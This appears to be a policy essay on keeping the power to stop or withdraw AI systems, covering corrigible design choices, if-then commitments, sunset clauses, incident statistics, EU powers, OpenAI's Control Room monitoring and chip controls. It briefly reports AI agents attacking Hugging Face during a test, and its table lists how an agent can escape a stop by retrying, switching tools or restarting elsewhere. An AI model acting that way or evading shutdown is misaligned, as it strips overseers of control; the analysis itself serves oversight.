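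To measure how often early action is mistaken, researchers would have to record warnings when people make them and track what happens after each one, including those that overseers ignore without consequence. Most warnings about AI are recent enough that researchers could still do this.

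## Proposals for keeping intervention possible

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that people should make choices they can still change after a technology has spread, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma. He recommended choices that are easy to correct, flexible and tolerant of error, and called them "corrigible" long before AI researchers applied the word to machines.

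A choice is easy to correct if people can find a mistake quickly and undo it without much expense. The hospital that bought an AI tool to sort its scans could have radiologists sort a random sample each week without seeing the tool's ranking, then compare their ranking with the tool's. It could also run one shift in ten without the tool, so that staff stay in practice and managers learn how long patients wait when it is off.

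Flexibility means keeping other options open. The hospital could sign one-year contracts, store its scans in a format that rival tools can read, and test a second supplier's tool every year. This helps only if the two suppliers' tools are built on different models, because withdrawing a shared model would disable both.

A choice is tolerant of error if a mistake does little harm before anyone notices it. The hospital could make sure a doctor looks at every scan within four hours, wherever the tool places it in the queue. If the tool missed an urgent case, the patient would wait longer than they should, but not until the next day.

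These precautions reduce what the tool saves. Running one shift in ten without it loses about a tenth of the saving, and the weekly checks take more time. Managers are also most likely to cancel the practice shifts when the hospital is busy, which is when it relies on the tool most.

### Making withdrawal less disruptive

Only the organisation that uses an AI system can keep its own staff in practice, though a regulator could require hospitals, banks and power companies to do so. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often because heavy use of automatic systems could weaken their skills. No one seems to have measured how much practice would have kept the Polish doctors' detection rate from falling, so a hospital would have to guess how many shifts are enough.

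A good fallback also makes a false alarm less harmful. In the threshold model, if late intervention works nine times in ten, halving the losses caused by both early and late intervention lowers the threshold for acting now from 0.067 to 0.04. The overseer could then act on weaker evidence and still lose less on average.

Substitutes also make withdrawing a model less disruptive, as they did when the Pentagon replaced Claude. But if a regulator had to stop every advanced model at once, a hospital would need staff who could work without them.

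Developers can also give notice before they retire a model, as OpenAI did the second time it withdrew GPT-4o. In China, rules in force since July 2026 require providers of human-like AI companions to tell users before a service ends, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Notice causes few problems when a retirement is routine, but it gives opponents time to organise and keeps the model available in the meantime.

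In an emergency there may be no time for notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An Axios headline that Perez cites put the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A developer that can cut off some users or functions without affecting the rest has a less disruptive option. Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government.

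Carmakers already fix some faults without taking cars off the road. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars over a driver-assistance feature by sending them a software update. An AI developer can do the same if it understands the fault. Otherwise, a partial fix may leave the danger in place while reassuring everyone.

### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment sets out what a lab or government will do if a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a dangerous-capability test. They can make the commitment before the model has customers or revenue to protect, and it requires little of them until the event occurs.

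OpenAI has had to act on such a commitment. Its Preparedness Framework says that if a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI will halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it couldn't rule out this level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was developing. It isolated the model and paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security controls, but development continued, as Perez recounts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as the company's reasons for slowing down later that month. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

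The commitment probably made OpenAI more careful, and it took effect before the public relied on Astra. But OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and decided what a halt required. In November it began letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations could make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a threshold, though OpenAI would still decide how to respond.

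Labs also make exceptions for competition. Anthropic's policy describes three competitive scenarios and commits the company to delaying development "as needed" in two of them. Perez also finds that none of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a model that is already running. The frameworks therefore provide least for the period when users and dependencies make stopping hardest.

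A law can bind a lab more firmly than the lab's own policy, but the lab's allies, whom the law is meant to guard against, can lobby to repeal it or persuade officials not to enforce it. Congress set a deadline for ByteDance to sell TikTok, and two presidents let the deadline pass without enforcing it. Legislators could make repeal harder, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. But that would also make a mistaken law harder to correct, which is the problem Collingridge wanted to avoid.

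Sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it, avoid some of this problem. Perez recommends them for emergency orders to stop AI. An order would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, so an order based on a false alarm couldn't stay in force indefinitely just because nobody lifted it.

A legislature could instead put the expiry date on a lab's permission to operate. The lab's allies would then have to win a vote to keep the licence, because it would end if legislators were evenly split and couldn't pass anything. A permanent licence would continue in that case. Some researchers have proposed building a similar rule into AI chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their authorisation.

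But renewal can become routine. Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. By then, investigators had used the powers for more than four years and argued that they needed them. A lab's customers could make the same argument each time its licence came up for renewal.

Release gates require a lab to pass a review before it moves a model from research to staff use, and again before it releases the model to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company has introduced such reviews. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that labs should have to document their safety case before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence, as a goal, because each new level of capability brings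 surprises.

Gates can stop a model while few people depend on it, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a lab under pressure from rivals has a reason to let a doubtful model through. The US government has no compulsory gate of its own. A June 2026 executive order asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for early access to new models, and under the order's terms, that request cannot be read as authorizing compulsory approval.

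### What stops harmful AI now

All these plans need someone with the power to stop an AI system. Perez examined how often this happens, using 1,213 incidents, drawn from a public database, in which AI was central to the harm. Two AI models from different labs classified each incident, and Perez settled disagreements using rules set in advance.

In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241:

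- companies withdrew or suspended the system in 76;
- government agencies ordered a stop in 58;
- courts did so in 41;
- platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34;
- an automatic cutoff worked in 32.

In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In 506, the technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or require its use. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing. For AI agents, robots and self-driving vehicles, however, missing technology was more common than missing authority, with 30 cases compared to 5.

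The 80% figure partly reflects its source, because a database of harms will leave out many cases in which someone stopped a system in time. The two models' judgments of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents, and Perez classified the spread of deepfakes as a legal gap when others might call it a technical one. The results don't compare systems with few users to systems with many, so they can't show whether growth made stopping harder. But they suggest that a better off-switch would have helped in only a minority of past cases.

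### Orders from courts and agencies

Courts and agencies can stop products that many people use. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. It required repairs before letting the aircraft fly again twenty months later. The aircraft's popularity gave it little protection because passengers could still travel on other planes.

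A stop can also go badly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government issued a new order to the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this wasn't contempt. An overseer that loses in court may therefore get a second try. But rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so lifting the halt didn't undo all its effects.

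Few laws give anyone similar power over AI. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service. Vietnam's law comes closest to dividing responsibility completely. Under it, developers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can order them to do so. In the United States, a bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Congress hasn't passed it.

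Even with authority, an overseer may have to act in several places to stop an AI agent:

| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What may go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's output | The model's provider | Other software carries out instructions the model has already given |
| The agent's access to tools | The company using the agent | The agent tries again or finds another tool |
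| The server running the agent's program | That company or a cloud provider | The program starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program continues with requests it has already sent |
| The computer chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls limit who buys chips, not how buyers use them |
| The electricity supply | A utility or data centre | Records of what happened are lost |

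No intervention in the table reverses a payment or recalls a message that the agent has already sent. Stopping a system at the wrong moment can also cause harm. In 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, following railway instructions. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, so the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez therefore wants everyone who controls part of an agent to agree on a shutdown plan before anyone uses the agent. Making and testing such plans would take time, and a plan could fail if one of the companies involved refused to cooperate or operated in another country.

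### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require providers of general-purpose AI models to limit a model's market access, withdraw it or recall it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

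The Commission hasn't tested these powers against a popular model. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose far more from a year's withdrawal than from one maximum fine, so it might choose to pay the fine. A withdrawal would also leave the model running outside Europe. European hospitals and businesses would bear much of the disruption, and they could press their governments to oppose the withdrawal.

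The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar. Companies that use these systems must suspend them if they have reason to think there is a serious risk. But Perez points out that no public authority can order anyone to press the button, and that these companies often have to rely on the provider to know whether a system is dangerous.

### OpenAI's Control Room

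OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to stop models during research. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring software checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the software sends the job's identifier to the system, which refuses the job's next request for model output. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions.

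If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the models stop. British railways used the same principle in 1898, when a driver who heard a warning explosive on the track had to treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal. Stopping by default is safe, but one fault in Control Room could interrupt all of OpenAI's most advanced research.

A fast switch helps only if someone decides to use it. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus vite* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that had not led to the expected stop. OpenAI's Control Room covers research, while ChatGPT and the company's other public services have separate arrangements. OpenAI could already switch off GPT-4o at any time in August 2025, and a faster switch would not have made its customers less angry.

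### Control over chips

Some researchers want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) divides this into the capacity to restrict three things: the training of new models, their use (inference), and further training that adds abilities to existing models. Most of the measures it lists work through the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

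Of 35 measures rated by how ready the technology was in July 2025, 15 faced no technical obstacle, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Twelve needed significant work. The other eight, including chips that report their own location and built-in controls on what chips can do, had no working prototype.

Barnett and his coauthors warn that chips will become harder to track the longer governments wait. The required controls also become more intrusive. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, governments could concentrate on large training runs. Afterwards they would have to control how people use the model, and if copies had spread widely, they might have to monitor ordinary computers. Overseers could therefore lose the chance to intervene even if nobody depended on the model or defended it.

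The United States already restricts chip exports, but no international system for halting AI exists. Such a system would need cooperation between rival governments, including the United States and China. It could also do a lot of damage if misused, since some of the measures involve tracking researchers and monitoring their computers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand government authority, but argue that acting early would keep the expansion smaller.

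### Putting resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and put much less weight on controlling the models themselves. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defences that depend on restricting access won't be enough.

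They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

If they are right, less depends on any single chance to intervene, because organisations would take years to build AI into their work and some problems would appear before withdrawing it became very disruptive. In an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but performed far worse in hospitals.

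Resilience also reduces the harm from intervening too late. Suppose better backups, faster software repairs and stronger public health systems reduce the loss caused by a failure from 100 to 20. In the threshold model, if late intervention works only half the time, the threshold for immediate action rises from 1.8% to 6.7%. The overseer could wait for better evidence in many cases where it would otherwise have to act.

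But slow organisational change can also make a change harder to reverse. A hospital that takes five years to reorganise around an AI tool might need as long to rehire and retrain its night staff. Some dangers don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. And a society can't recover from a catastrophe that destroys it, so someone who thinks AI could cause one has a strong reason to want the power to stop it as well.

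The two approaches compete for money and political attention more than they conflict in practice. A hospital that can work without its AI tool copes better if the tool fails, and a regulator can more easily decide to withdraw it. Kapoor and his coauthors would disagree with Barnett's group mainly over surveillance of chips and research, which is a heavy burden if the feared danger never appears.
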